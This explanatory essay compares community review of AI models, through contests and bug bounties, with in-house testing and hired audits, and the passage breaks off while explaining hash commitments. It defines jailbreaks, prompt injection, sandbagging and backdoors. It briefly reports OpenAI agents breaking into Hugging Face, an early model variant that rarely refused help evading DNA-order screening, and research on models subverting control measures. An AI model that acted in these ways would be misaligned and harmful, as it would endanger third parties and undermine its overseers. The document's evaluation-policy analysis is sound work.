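# Community Review of AI Models: Open Participation, Competitions and Rewards in Safety Evaluation

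## What community review is and where the idea comes from

Community review is the evaluation of an AI model by many outside reviewers, mostly self-selected, in place of or alongside one appointed evaluator. More usually, the developer's own staff test the model (in-house evaluation), or the developer appoints an outside firm or institute to assess its model or practices (a hired auditor). In a community review, an organiser sets the rules, hosts the model and pays out rewards with money from a sponsor, often the developer under review. The reviewers work alone or in teams to find flaws in the model.

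In community review, a flaw is a condition or behaviour that lets a system break a safety or security policy, written or unwritten. A finding is one reviewer's report of a flaw. A finding can be invalid or duplicate an earlier report, so the number of findings may not match the number of flaws.

In community review, people with different skills and habits try different things, so a crowd should catch flaws that one team misses. It is much less clear what anyone can conclude when the crowd finds nothing. The practice developed in software security. In 2024, Hats Finance, a blockchain security project, proposed a version for AI models that copies the contests its industry holds to find errors in financial code.

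Community review is easy to confuse with other activities that involve a crowd and an AI model, such as collecting user complaints. A company that collects complaints learns about the failures its customers happen to run into, whereas a reviewer looks for failures under rules that define what is in scope. The distinction is not always clear. HackAI's vendor page *Business Model* describes a scheme that rewards people for sending in jailbreaks, biased answers and factual errors through a browser extension, but the product is a dataset that AI companies license, not an assessment of one submitted model.

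Some leaderboards rank models by public voting. Visitors compare the answers of two models and vote for the one they prefer, and enough votes produce a ranking. Because the ranking measures preference, a model could rank first and still give dangerous instructions to someone who knows how to ask.

The term "decentralised AI" often has nothing to do with community review. At HackerNoon's *Decentralize AI Hackathon*, for instance, it covers distributed computing networks, open systems for running models and permanent data storage. Spreading a model's training over many computers affects who supplies the hardware but does not determine who checks the result. A model trained in a single company's data centre can also go through community review.

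### Models, agents and the ways they fail

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then produces new text piece by piece. It can summarise, translate, answer questions and write code. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools that let it take actions, such as reading email, searching the web, looking up a customer's account or making a payment. An agent that misbehaves may therefore make a payment it shouldn't, as well as produce bad text.

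Safeguards are measures a developer adds to prevent harmful output or actions. Some are part of the model's training. Others are outside the model, such as filters that screen its inputs and outputs, or limits on which tools an agent may use without a person's approval.

Red teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public example. The AI developer Anthropic and HackerOne, a company that runs security testing programmes, invited outsiders to attack a demonstration version of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wanted to test one safeguard, a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers.

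Prompt injection is a related attack in which an attacker's text gets a model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in material that an agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email, and they divert it from its user's task. Indirect injection is arguably worse for agents, because the user has done nothing wrong and may never see the injected text. Prompt injection overlaps somewhat with jailbreaking, which gets a model to do things it would otherwise refuse, but the defining feature of injection is whose instructions the model follows.

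Outsiders who find such flaws can earn money in two main ways. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for each valid finding within a stated scope. A competition runs for a set period and offers a fixed prize pool. The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind the Ethereum blockchain, has used both. Its *Fusaka $2,000,000 Audit Contest!* (2025) announced a four-week competition, starting on 15 September 2025, to find vulnerabilities in a coming upgrade of the network. The foundation also kept an ongoing bounty of up to $250,000 for vulnerabilities in the wider Ethereum protocol.

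### Smart contracts and audit contests

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single party can rewrite it. A smart contract is a program on such a ledger that carries out an agreement automatically once certain conditions hold. For example, it might release a loan when a borrower deposits collateral, without a bank. Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Smart Contracts*, explain why errors in these programs cost so much. The code moves money by itself, its owners typically cannot change it after launch, and nobody can reverse the transactions. By the end of 2023, users had lost a reported $7.6 billion to exploits and hacks. In March 2023, an attacker took about $200 million from Euler Finance, a lending platform, by exploiting errors in its borrowing and liquidation code.

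Projects therefore pay people to read the code, ideally before launch. The conventional way is to hire a security firm for a fixed fee. An audit contest opens the review to a crowd instead. A project publishes its contracts and promises a prize pool, participants have a couple of weeks to submit findings, and the pool is divided according to how severe and how unusual each finding is. Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024) credits the platform Code4rena with introducing the format. Code4rena announced its closure in May 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's clients* (2026).

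Code4rena's *Competitions*, part of the platform's own documentation, describes the procedure. A sponsor sets up the award pool, and the code then opens to anyone who registers, typically for one to three weeks. After the deadline, a judge decides on the validity, severity and quality of each submission. The sponsor and participants have 48 hours to comment on these preliminary decisions before the judge makes them final. Awards are then distributed, and the valid findings are compiled in a report, which is usually public. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform had facilitated more than 450 audits. The paper says the format is appealing because automated tools raise many false alarms and struggle with errors in business logic, while a private audit depends on the perspectives of a few people.

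A contest that ended in November 2026 gives some support to that last point. *Shuttle* (2026), a paper on automated auditing, gives the figures without naming the project. A prize pool of $50,000 drew submissions from 896 researchers, and the organisers confirmed 452 distinct issues, of which 8 were of high severity, 64 medium, 151 low and 229 informational. No entrant found more than 6 of the 8 high-severity issues. One of the eight would have let an attacker drain a shared pool of funds, and only 13 researchers reported it. Even a very good auditor working alone would probably have missed something important. The entrants in present-day contests also include software. One of those that found six was an AI workflow with extra steps to check its findings before submission, and it finished third overall.

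The best data available do not show whether such contests prevent losses. Landsman and colleagues linked nearly 10,000 audit reports to thousands of blockchain finance projects that launched between January 2020 and January 2025. Having an audit was not reliably associated with a lower risk of a breach, but having one from a leading firm was, and so was using "decentralized auditors". Landsman and colleagues use that term for bounty hunters, who mostly test live systems after launch under a standing offer, rather than for contest participants. The result is encouraging for bug bounties, though the data are observational, but it does not necessarily apply to contests that run for a few weeks before launch.

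### The Hats Finance proposal

Hats Finance ran contests of this kind itself, until it announced that its hosted website and servers would go offline on 31 December 2025, as ChainCatcher's *Hats Finance* (2025) reported. Its proposal to do the same for AI models appeared in a sponsored article, Cointelegraph's *What are the hidden costs of prioritizing commercial interests over AI safety?* (2024). Cointelegraph is a news site about cryptocurrency. Its own page shows no date, but CoinMarketCap, a site that tracks crypto prices, carries a repost among other articles of 23 July 2024, which is the best available date. Since the piece is promotion for an organisation that sold audit contests, it is a statement of what Hats wanted to offer and no evidence that the method works. The process has five steps:

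1. A developer submits an AI model for review.
2. Participation is open, so that reviewers come forward from a wide community.
3. Experts with varied backgrounds evaluate the model.
4. Reviewers earn rewards for what they find.
5. A safety report sets out the results.

Submission, open entry, rewards and a closing report all have direct counterparts in the Code4rena procedure. The third step needs the most adaptation for AI. A smart-contract contest needs people who can read code and think about money, while recognising a harmful answer from a language model may require knowledge of medicine, law, or insults in a language that none of the developer's staff speak.

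Software bugs and AI model flaws also differ in what counts as proof. *SPECA* (Kamba and Sannai, 2026) reports that the Fusaka contest required a working demonstration for every finding above the informational level. Severity depended on how much of the network a flaw could affect, from more than 0.01% for a low rating to more than 50% for a critical one. A judge could run the demonstration and check the result. A language model, however, may respond differently to the same input, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a response is harmful. Programmers can also often fix a bug by correcting a faulty line of code, while training a model to refuse one jailbreak may leave close variants of it working. These differences don't rule out the analogy, but a good record in smart contracts would be weaker evidence that community review works for AI models than the shared format suggests.

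There appears to be no public record of an AI model going through the five steps at Hats. The latest competitions on Hats Finance's website were for Raft Finance, Gravita Protocol and Lodestar Finance, all blockchain finance projects. Hats Finance's separate overview of its services lists public contests, private contests for approved auditors and continuous audits of new code, but doesn't mention AI models. The most similar blockchain project seems to be a hackathon project described on ETHGlobal's *AI Samurai* page. Its users pick a model and a testing scenario, then try to deceive the model. If they find a risk, they can claim reward tokens after a period in which other users can dispute the claim. There is no sign that this project has completed a review either.

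Other organisations have tried most parts of community review on AI systems without a blockchain. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, held one on AI agents with the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the co-sponsors, and 161 of the thousands of participants won cash from a $171,800 pool. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* is a winner's account of a contest at the hacker convention DEF CON, where competitors looked for flaws in the language model OLMo and a panel of judges assessed their reports. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a government exercise with a varied group of reviewers. In its latest round, over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested AI applications for data leaks. Exercises like these are better evidence for judging community review of AI than anything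 Hats did.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has built a customer-service agent that answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds for online shops. Under its policy, the agent must not show one customer's data to another, grant refunds outside the shop's rules, or obey instructions hidden in the messages and documents it reads. The developer, acting as sponsor, submits the agent to a 30-day competition with a $100,000 prize pool. Participants report 1,000 findings by the closing date.

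At this point nobody knows how many flaws the agent has. Some findings will describe behaviour that the policy allows or that the reviewer misread. In many others, different people will probably report the same few tricks. Two reviewers may describe the same improper refund in different words, and somebody will have to decide whether that is one flaw or two. If every finding were valid and the reward were split equally, each would earn $100, which is little for a serious data leak and generous for a rude reply.

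Real contests give only a rough idea of how many of the example's 1,000 findings might remain after review. The Fusaka contest, which covered the software that runs the Ethereum network rather than smart contracts, offered $2 million and drew 366 submissions. Kamba and Sannai count 101 of them (27.6%) as valid, a rate that would leave 276 valid findings in the example. Gravita Protocol's contest at Hats, with a pool of $105,000, lists 14 findings. The published Code4rena reports that Zhang and colleagues processed averaged about 20 findings each (7,711 from 388 reports). The November 2026 contest, with half the example's budget, ended with 452 distinct issues, about half of them informational. Much of this variation must come from differences in the code under review, the number of entrants and what each organiser agreed to count, so the total of 1,000 is very weak evidence of how safe the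 agent is.

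## Community review compared with in-house evaluators and hired auditors

The argument for handing safety evaluation to a community runs roughly as follows:

1. In-house evaluators have a conflict of interest, because their employer wants to release the model.
2. Many varied searchers find flaws that one team misses.
3. Outsiders can reach enough of the system to find the flaws that matter.
4. Therefore, safety review should move to a community.

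It seems right that a community should work alongside in-house evaluators and hired auditors, not replace them. Developers have a conflict of interest, and a crowd probably finds flaws that one team misses, but some of the most serious risks arise in places a crowd can't inspect.

### The conflict of interest

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They think a company's own evaluations tend to fall short partly because the company deciding whether a model is too risky to release is also pursuing capability, speed and market position. This puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. Internal testing would have limits even if everyone involved were honest, because one company is unlikely to have all the expertise needed to anticipate how its system could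 cause harm, and people who work closely together tend to keep their doubts to themselves.

As evidence, they point to government institutes in the UK and the US, which tested models before release and found safety issues that the developers then addressed. In-house testing had evidently missed these issues, though not necessarily because of a conflict of interest. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have some stake in the conclusion.

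The incentive problem is hard to deny, but its severity probably varies a lot between flaws. In the invented example of the customer-service agent, shops that lose money to improper refunds will complain or leave, so the developer has a good reason to find that flaw itself. The problem should be worst where the harm falls on people who aren't the developer's customers.

Developers usually sponsor the competitions too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on Anthropic's filters of that name, reports that the company took applications for a bounty programme and invited 405 people to attack its system, although not all became active. Most had experience with jailbreaking and some were full-time bounty hunters, so this was a serious test, but Anthropic still chose the target and the participants.

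Sponsors can have even more control in a smart-contract contest. Fav_Truffe's *Audit Competition Proposal for Pool Together V5 Smart Contracts by Hats Finance* offered a contest to PoolTogether, a blockchain savings project. PoolTogether would put up the prize money and keep whatever it didn't pay out. Hats staff said in the same discussion that PoolTogether would also appoint the committee that decides which findings are valid and how severe they are, because nobody understands code better than its creators. PoolTogether would therefore be judging findings about its own product, and could save money by rejecting them. Hats Finance had the opposite incentive, since its fee was 20% of the payout.

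Community reviewers have an advantage over in-house staff because they earn more by finding flaws and usually don't depend on the developer for a salary. But the conflict of interest shifts to the people who set the scope and judge the findings, who may still answer to the developer.

Hired auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the developer typically decides whether to give them access and often pays them. An auditor who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften bad news. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the company under audit and that audit firms avoid relying on any single client for a large part of their revenue. They also want research into other sources of payment, such as insurers, industry levies or funds run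 by regulators, but they don't endorse any of these because there is little evidence on how well they work. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the independence of outside evaluators and the state of their science.

### What a crowd finds that one team misses

In the smart-contract contest of November 2026, the AI workflow that *Shuttle* describes found 34 of the 72 high- and medium-severity issues, the second-highest total. Almost every entrant therefore missed more than half of what the crowd found together. But this is a comparison of the crowd with its individual members, not with a hired firm, which can put several people on the same code for weeks and let them talk to the developers. Nobody knows how many of the 72 issues such a team would have found.

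Hats Finance's pitch to PoolTogether offers a more direct comparison. It lists six contests, five of them for projects that already had at least one professional audit:

| Project | Earlier audits | Prize pool | Paid out | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMEX Finance | 1 | $67,500 | $45,000 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Raft Finance | 1 | $80,000 | $64,000 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Gravita Protocol | 2 | $105,000 | $30,000 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
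| Lodestar Finance | 1 | $30,000 | $14,100 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Hats Finance itself | 3 | $40,000 | $31,000 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Participants in the five contests found six high-severity and 25 medium-severity issues in code that professionals had already examined. One of the five projects was Raft, whose code the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed for two weeks in April 2023. The firm's report, *Raft* (2023), lists eight issues, none of high severity. Contest participants then found three high-severity issues, as many as Hats reported for Fuji Finance, the sixth project on its list, which had no earlier audit.

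These figures don't show whether a crowd finds flaws that a professional firm would miss. Hats chose the cases to sell contests, so it had reason to leave out any contest that found nothing. Any second review might also have found the same flaws. If Raft had spent the $64,000 on another firm, that firm might have found all three high-severity flaws, or none. The projects' own committees presumably decided what counted as high or medium severity, so the ratings may not be comparable between rows.

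The two reviews in each pair may not have covered the same code. Developers change their programs after an audit, and new code can contain new flaws. Zealynx's *Shadow Arena #014*, a training exercise based on the Raft contest, dates the contest to May 2023 but describes the Trail of Bits audit as running in parallel. If so, contestants may have seen some code that did not yet include the auditors' fixes.

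The biggest gap in the table is the number of flaws that both kinds of review missed. Raft had at least one. On 10 November 2023, an attacker used a rounding error to create about $6.7 million of Raft's stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a steady value, without the assets that should have backed it. Raft wrote in its post-mortem that Trail of Bits and Hats Finance had both audited the exploited contracts without detecting the vulnerabilities. Another project, KyberSwap, lost funds to an attacker later that month. Blockworks' *Latest DeFi exploits show audits are no guarantee* reported that KyberSwap had also gone through both professional audits and a contest, on the platform Sherlock. Two failures are too few to show how often this happens, but a professional audit followed by a contest can still miss a very expensive flaw.

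PoolTogether's reason for turning down Hats is evidence on the other side. Its code had already been through a Code4rena contest and an audit by the firm 0xMacro. A member of the PoolTogether team wrote that the two had "found very similar issues", which gave him confidence in the coverage, and that completely different issues would have meant more auditing. When a crowd and a firm search independently and find mostly the same issues, there are probably fewer left to find, although both could miss the same problems. The Hats table has no data on overlap.

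In a controlled comparison, a crowd and a hired team would review the same version of a product with equal budgets, without seeing each other's findings. Researchers would repeat this across many products and then count the flaws that came to light afterwards. No public study of this kind appears to exist for smart contracts or AI models.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to this comparison, though it compares bounty hunters only with in-house staff, not with hired auditors. The researchers collected 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 on Firefox, each set covering more than a decade. Outsiders sent about 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones. The researchers reasoned that if outsiders find the same kinds of flaws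 as staff, a company might do better to expand its own team.

The two groups' reports differed significantly in the type of error, its severity, the part of the browser and the programming language involved. They also differed in whether the flaw affected versions in general use. In Chromium, 78.9% of outside reports concerned such versions, against 50.1% of internal ones. A second person independently reported only about 4% to 12% of flaws, depending on the browser and version, though fixing a flaw quickly leaves less time for anyone else to find it.

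This is decent evidence that outsiders complement in-house staff. However, it is observational, and some of the difference may reflect where each group looked, since far more outsiders reported flaws in released versions than in unreleased ones. The bounty hunters were also an imperfect stand-in for real attackers. Of the Chromium flaws known to have been exploited, 71.4% were of high severity, compared with 45.3% of those that outsiders reported, although there were only 37 exploited flaws. The study examined browser code, so its results may not carry over to the behaviour of a language model.

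A large crowd doesn't guarantee even coverage either. In *On The Limitations of Audit Competitions*, Paul Len (2024) of Runtime Verification notes that five platforms were hosting ten contests at the same time in August 2024. He argues that the best auditors couldn't have examined all ten properly, so some projects may have received only junior reviewers. He also expects contestants to look for the severe flaws they specialise in and then move on, leaving the duller parts of the code with little attention. Len's firm sells audits and so competes with contests for the same budgets, but his concern is reasonable.

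### What outsiders can reach

Anyone can look for a flaw that an ordinary user could trigger. Typing a jailbreak into a public chatbot, or hiding an instruction in an email that an agent reads, requires no inside knowledge of the company. Outsiders testing for such flaws work under much the same conditions as real attackers, and they generally have enough access to the system.

It does much worse for risks that come from how a company trains, stores and uses its models. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, by third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information. Under their proposal, a hired auditor could examine several things that a crowd normally can't:

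- Internal records, such as board minutes, incident reports, risk assessments and the emails in which managers approved a release.
- Training, including the methods and data, saved versions of the model from earlier stages, and records of computing use that might expose an undisclosed training run.
- Security practice, through access controls, system logs, monitoring tools and interviews with staff.
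- Unreleased models, including those that only employees use and versions with few safeguards, which give an idea of the worst case if the safeguards fail.

Confidentiality is the main obstacle to giving a crowd the material that auditors see. An auditor can sign a non-disclosure agreement and work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. A developer can hardly arrange that for several hundred people, some of them anonymous, and some of the records would help an attacker. In the invented example, reviewers could discover that the customer-service agent leaks data, but not that a manager had known about the leak for months or that the shops were running a different version from the one submitted.

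These gaps matter more if the dangerous behaviour occurs before release. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they run internally (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models from inside companies and so has an interest in the argument, but a competition that opens when the model is finished would have come too late.

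Hired auditors often lack this access too. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them, so they could easily miss an undisclosed model. At the second, they work for months, reproduce some of the company's own tests and check that the deployed system is the one they examined. The third requires years of continuous monitoring, and the fourth should remain reliable even if the company tries hard to deceive its auditors. The paper recommends the lowest level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and it describes the top two as not yet feasible. An auditor at the lowest level may have little more access to the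 model than a crowd does, and a crowd has many more people to test it.

Access for auditors has since improved, at least in what companies have promised. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that frontier AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them or their successors under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff would work on site and review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. Both organisations could tell the public about their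 working conditions or their findings, which partly makes up for the material being secret.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed these agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. By early December, Apollo's head of research was also complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) noted that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Whichever account is right, a hired auditor's access depends on what the developer agrees to show.

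Even an auditor with access to all of a company's documents would still have to decide what to look for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies make few standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control.

### Whether a community should replace the other evaluators

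If different groups find different flaws, a developer that replaces its in-house team or auditor with community review will miss the flaws that only they would have found. The developer's conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to make the final judgement, but it doesn't justify ending in-house testing. Staff can start testing long before there is a model to submit, and they have to fix the flaws in any case.

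Advocates of hired audits also recommend other kinds of review. Brundage and colleagues describe auditing as a complement to internal safety work, and they consider loosely structured red teaming essential for finding failures that a standard procedure might miss. Len suggests that a blockchain project spend at most half of its initial security budget on contest prizes, and less if the project is large. An audit firm would review the design and prepare the code before the contest, then help with fixes and check the final version afterward. This order makes sense for AI too, because it avoids paying a crowd to find flaws that a routine check would catch.

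Current policy in the United States leans towards in-house teams and hired auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. None of the five dated commitments involves an open competition or a bounty.

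Cost is the strongest practical argument for community review. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level $1 million or more. The prize pools in the Hats table ranged from $30,000 to $105,000. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner found in a 2013 study that Chrome's bounty programme had cost about $580,000 over three years for 501 bounties, or roughly $1,160 each. Network Computing reported that rewards averaged $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 a day for one developer on a browser security team.

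These prices are old, and rewards are only part of the cost, since someone also has to read the submissions and answer questions. Len quotes a lead developer who spent most of his working time doing this during the first two weeks of a contest. The comparison with audits is also rough, because a prize pool pays for a search for flaws, while an audit can also cover the company's records and decisions.

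A small developer that can afford only one outside review may have to choose between a competition and an auditor. A competition might well be the better choice for a product like the customer-service agent, which an attacker would target through messages and documents. An auditor with real inside access seems more valuable for a company that trains frontier models and uses them internally before release, if the company will grant that access.

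| | In-house evaluation | Hired auditor | Community review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Low. The evaluators' employer wants to release the model. | Moderate. The auditor is an outsider, but the developer controls access and often pays. | Mixed. Reviewers gain by finding flaws, but the developer often sponsors the review and may judge the findings. |
| Access | Potentially everything, including models still in training. | Whatever the developer agrees to, from the public product to records, staff and unreleased models. | Usually only the submitted model or product. |
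| Breadth | A limited range of people who know the system well. | A small team, with specialists if needed. It can cover the company as well as the model. | Many people and methods, with uneven attention. |
| Cost | Salaries and computing. | Perhaps $300,000–$600,000 for a basic audit of a frontier developer, and $1 million or more for a deeper one. | $30,000–$105,000 in prizes for the Hats contests above, plus staff time. |
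| Continuity | Continuous, from early development onwards. | Usually a snapshot, though some pilots last for weeks or months. | A few weeks for a competition, ongoing for a bug bounty. |

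## What the developer submits and what stays confidential

A submission is everything that reviewers need in order to test the same system under the same rules. For the customer-service agent in the invented example, it would have five parts:

1. A fixed model version, which the developer leaves unchanged until the review closes.
2. The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything, and the agent's tools, here order look-up and refunds.
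3. A test environment, such as a copy of a shop with made-up customers and no real money.
4. A scope, which lists what counts as a flaw. Showing one customer's address to another would count, while a rude reply might not.
5. Rules of conduct. Reviewers might have to use only test accounts, stop if they reach real data, and tell the organiser about a finding before they tell anyone else.

Changing any of the first three parts produces a different system. If the developer adds a new tool halfway through the month, the first two weeks of testing are weak evidence about the agent that goes on sale.

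Keeping the version fixed is hard. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, an ongoing scheme on HackerOne, gives participants free access to a test version that mirrors the model and filters of its latest product. This keeps the review up to date, but an attack that fails in March and one that succeeds in June may have been tried on different systems. Reviewers who access a model over the internet also can't verify that it stays the same. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, suggest repeating some test items to see whether the answers change. They concede that a developer who commits to one version could still secretly route requests to another component, and they would label results from remotely accessed models as lower assurance than results from models that the organiser runs itself.

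A bounty programme's scope can exclude many attacks. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that pays for prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. This saves staff from investigating flukes. However, it excludes an attack that works once in 20 attempts, even though an attacker who made 60 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). Someone who plants instructions on a popular web page may get far more attempts. The programme also excludes jailbreaks, some of which OpenAI handles in private campaigns.

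For agents, the test environment is a safety measure. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the company builds simulated environments, attacks them itself and with outside help to see whether an agent could escape, and then monitors the agents. Gray Swan's rules require a human participant to direct each agent under test. Anyone caught ignoring a misbehaving agent is barred from that competition and future ones.

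### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and some ability to retrain it, and white-box access gives full access to the internals. The black-box category includes both the ordinary product and versions without safeguards. Giving a crowd one is very different from giving it the other, so I treat them separately below.

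Reviewers can find jailbreaks, prompt injections, data leaks and tool misuse with ordinary access to the product, through a chat window or a programming interface. A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the model may be unable to help, it may have refused, or a filter outside the model may have blocked the attempt. Limits on how many requests a user can send may also leave too few results for reliable statistics.

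The developer can switch off the filters outside the model, or supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. Removing these safeguards lets evaluators see what the model can do and how much each layer of protection contributes. The developer can also show evaluators the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before an answer, which helps them tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

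Reviewers who test only the ordinary product can miss a weakness that its filters hide. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of a single version of OpenAI's model under several safeguard settings. One benchmark contained requests for help evading the checks on orders of synthetic DNA. With full safeguards, the model's filters blocked every request. With the biological filters off, an early variant refused only 2.1%, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same condition. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even with those filters off. A crowd testing the fully protected model would have seen every request blocked and could not have known that the early variant refused almost none of them on its own.

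The next step is fine-tuning, or training the model further on data the evaluator chooses. This can bring out harmful abilities that ordinary prompting misses, so it gives a better estimate of the worst case. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable where customers can fine-tune the model or the developer releases the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), because an attacker could then fine-tune it too.

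Grey-box access can also include log-probabilities. A model builds an answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. An evaluator who can see the logarithms of these probabilities can add them up along a given answer:

log P(answer) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + log P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) + …

Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who only reads outputs would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, whereas the sum gives the probability directly. But the sum covers only one exact wording, and the model may be able to convey the same thing in many others.

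White-box access includes the activations, which are the values inside the network as it processes an input, and the gradients, which measure how its output would respond to small changes. It is the best level of access for finding sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, or a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. A reviewer could send millions of ordinary questions without hitting that trigger. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Anyone can get white-box access to a model whose weights are public.

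Evaluators also need information and time. Charnock and colleagues combine the three into access levels, which they match to the standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

- AL1 provides black-box access, including versions without safeguards, along with the system prompt and basic facts about training and safety measures.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's own tests. They think leading companies could offer it now.
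- AL3 adds the internals, full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data. It remains experimental.

Public competitions generally don't meet even AL1. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that every model on the company's public platform has its guardrails in place. This matters little for the customer-service agent, but it seriously limits a review meant to establish what a frontier model could do in the wrong hands.

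Crowd testers often get more time than professional evaluators. AL1 calls for at least 20 business days, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, 15 weekdays counting both dates, with updated variants arriving partway through. The testing period for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biological bounty ran from 28 April to 27 July 2026, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. But more time doesn't make up for missing access, since even three months of typing questions is a poor way to look for a backdoor.

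### The developer's secrets

The weights are the most valuable thing a developer has to protect, because anyone with a copy can run the model indefinitely and strip out its safeguards. Reviewers rarely need a copy. Under structured access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and evaluators use an interface that permits only certain operations. This reduces the risk of leaking confidential information but doesn't remove it. Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities can reveal details such as a model's size and architecture, and that evaluators who work for several companies may accidentally carry knowledge from one to another.

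Unreleased products are also commercially sensitive, but showing them to reviewers lets the developer fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack filters that the company had not yet deployed. An earlier Anthropic programme offered the same kind of early access, with up to $15,000 for a new jailbreak in a high-risk field.

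The usual legal tool is a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), under which a reviewer promises not to reveal specified information. An NDA costs little to draw up, but it excludes people who want to stay anonymous, and suing someone after a leak doesn't make the information secret again. Developers can also set accounts to expire, log every action, and have reviewers read documents in a room on site. These measures take staff time, which may be scarce during a launch.

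Secure computing may eventually reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that can run a test on a model while keeping the model hidden from the tester and the test hidden from the developer. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, so a developer could in principle use one to prove that the model on sale is the one under review. Charnock and colleagues report that enclaves still need all parties online at the same time, and that such tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large computations.

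### The reviewer's unpaid finding

Reviewers need secrecy too. To earn a reward, they have to show the sponsor what they found, and a dishonest sponsor could then fix the flaw and pay nothing. A rival who saw the finding could submit it first.

A hash commitment solves part of this problem. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but working backwards from the string to the file is infeasible in practice, as is finding a second file that gives the same string. The reviewer proceeds as follows:

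1. Write the report m and choose a long random string r.
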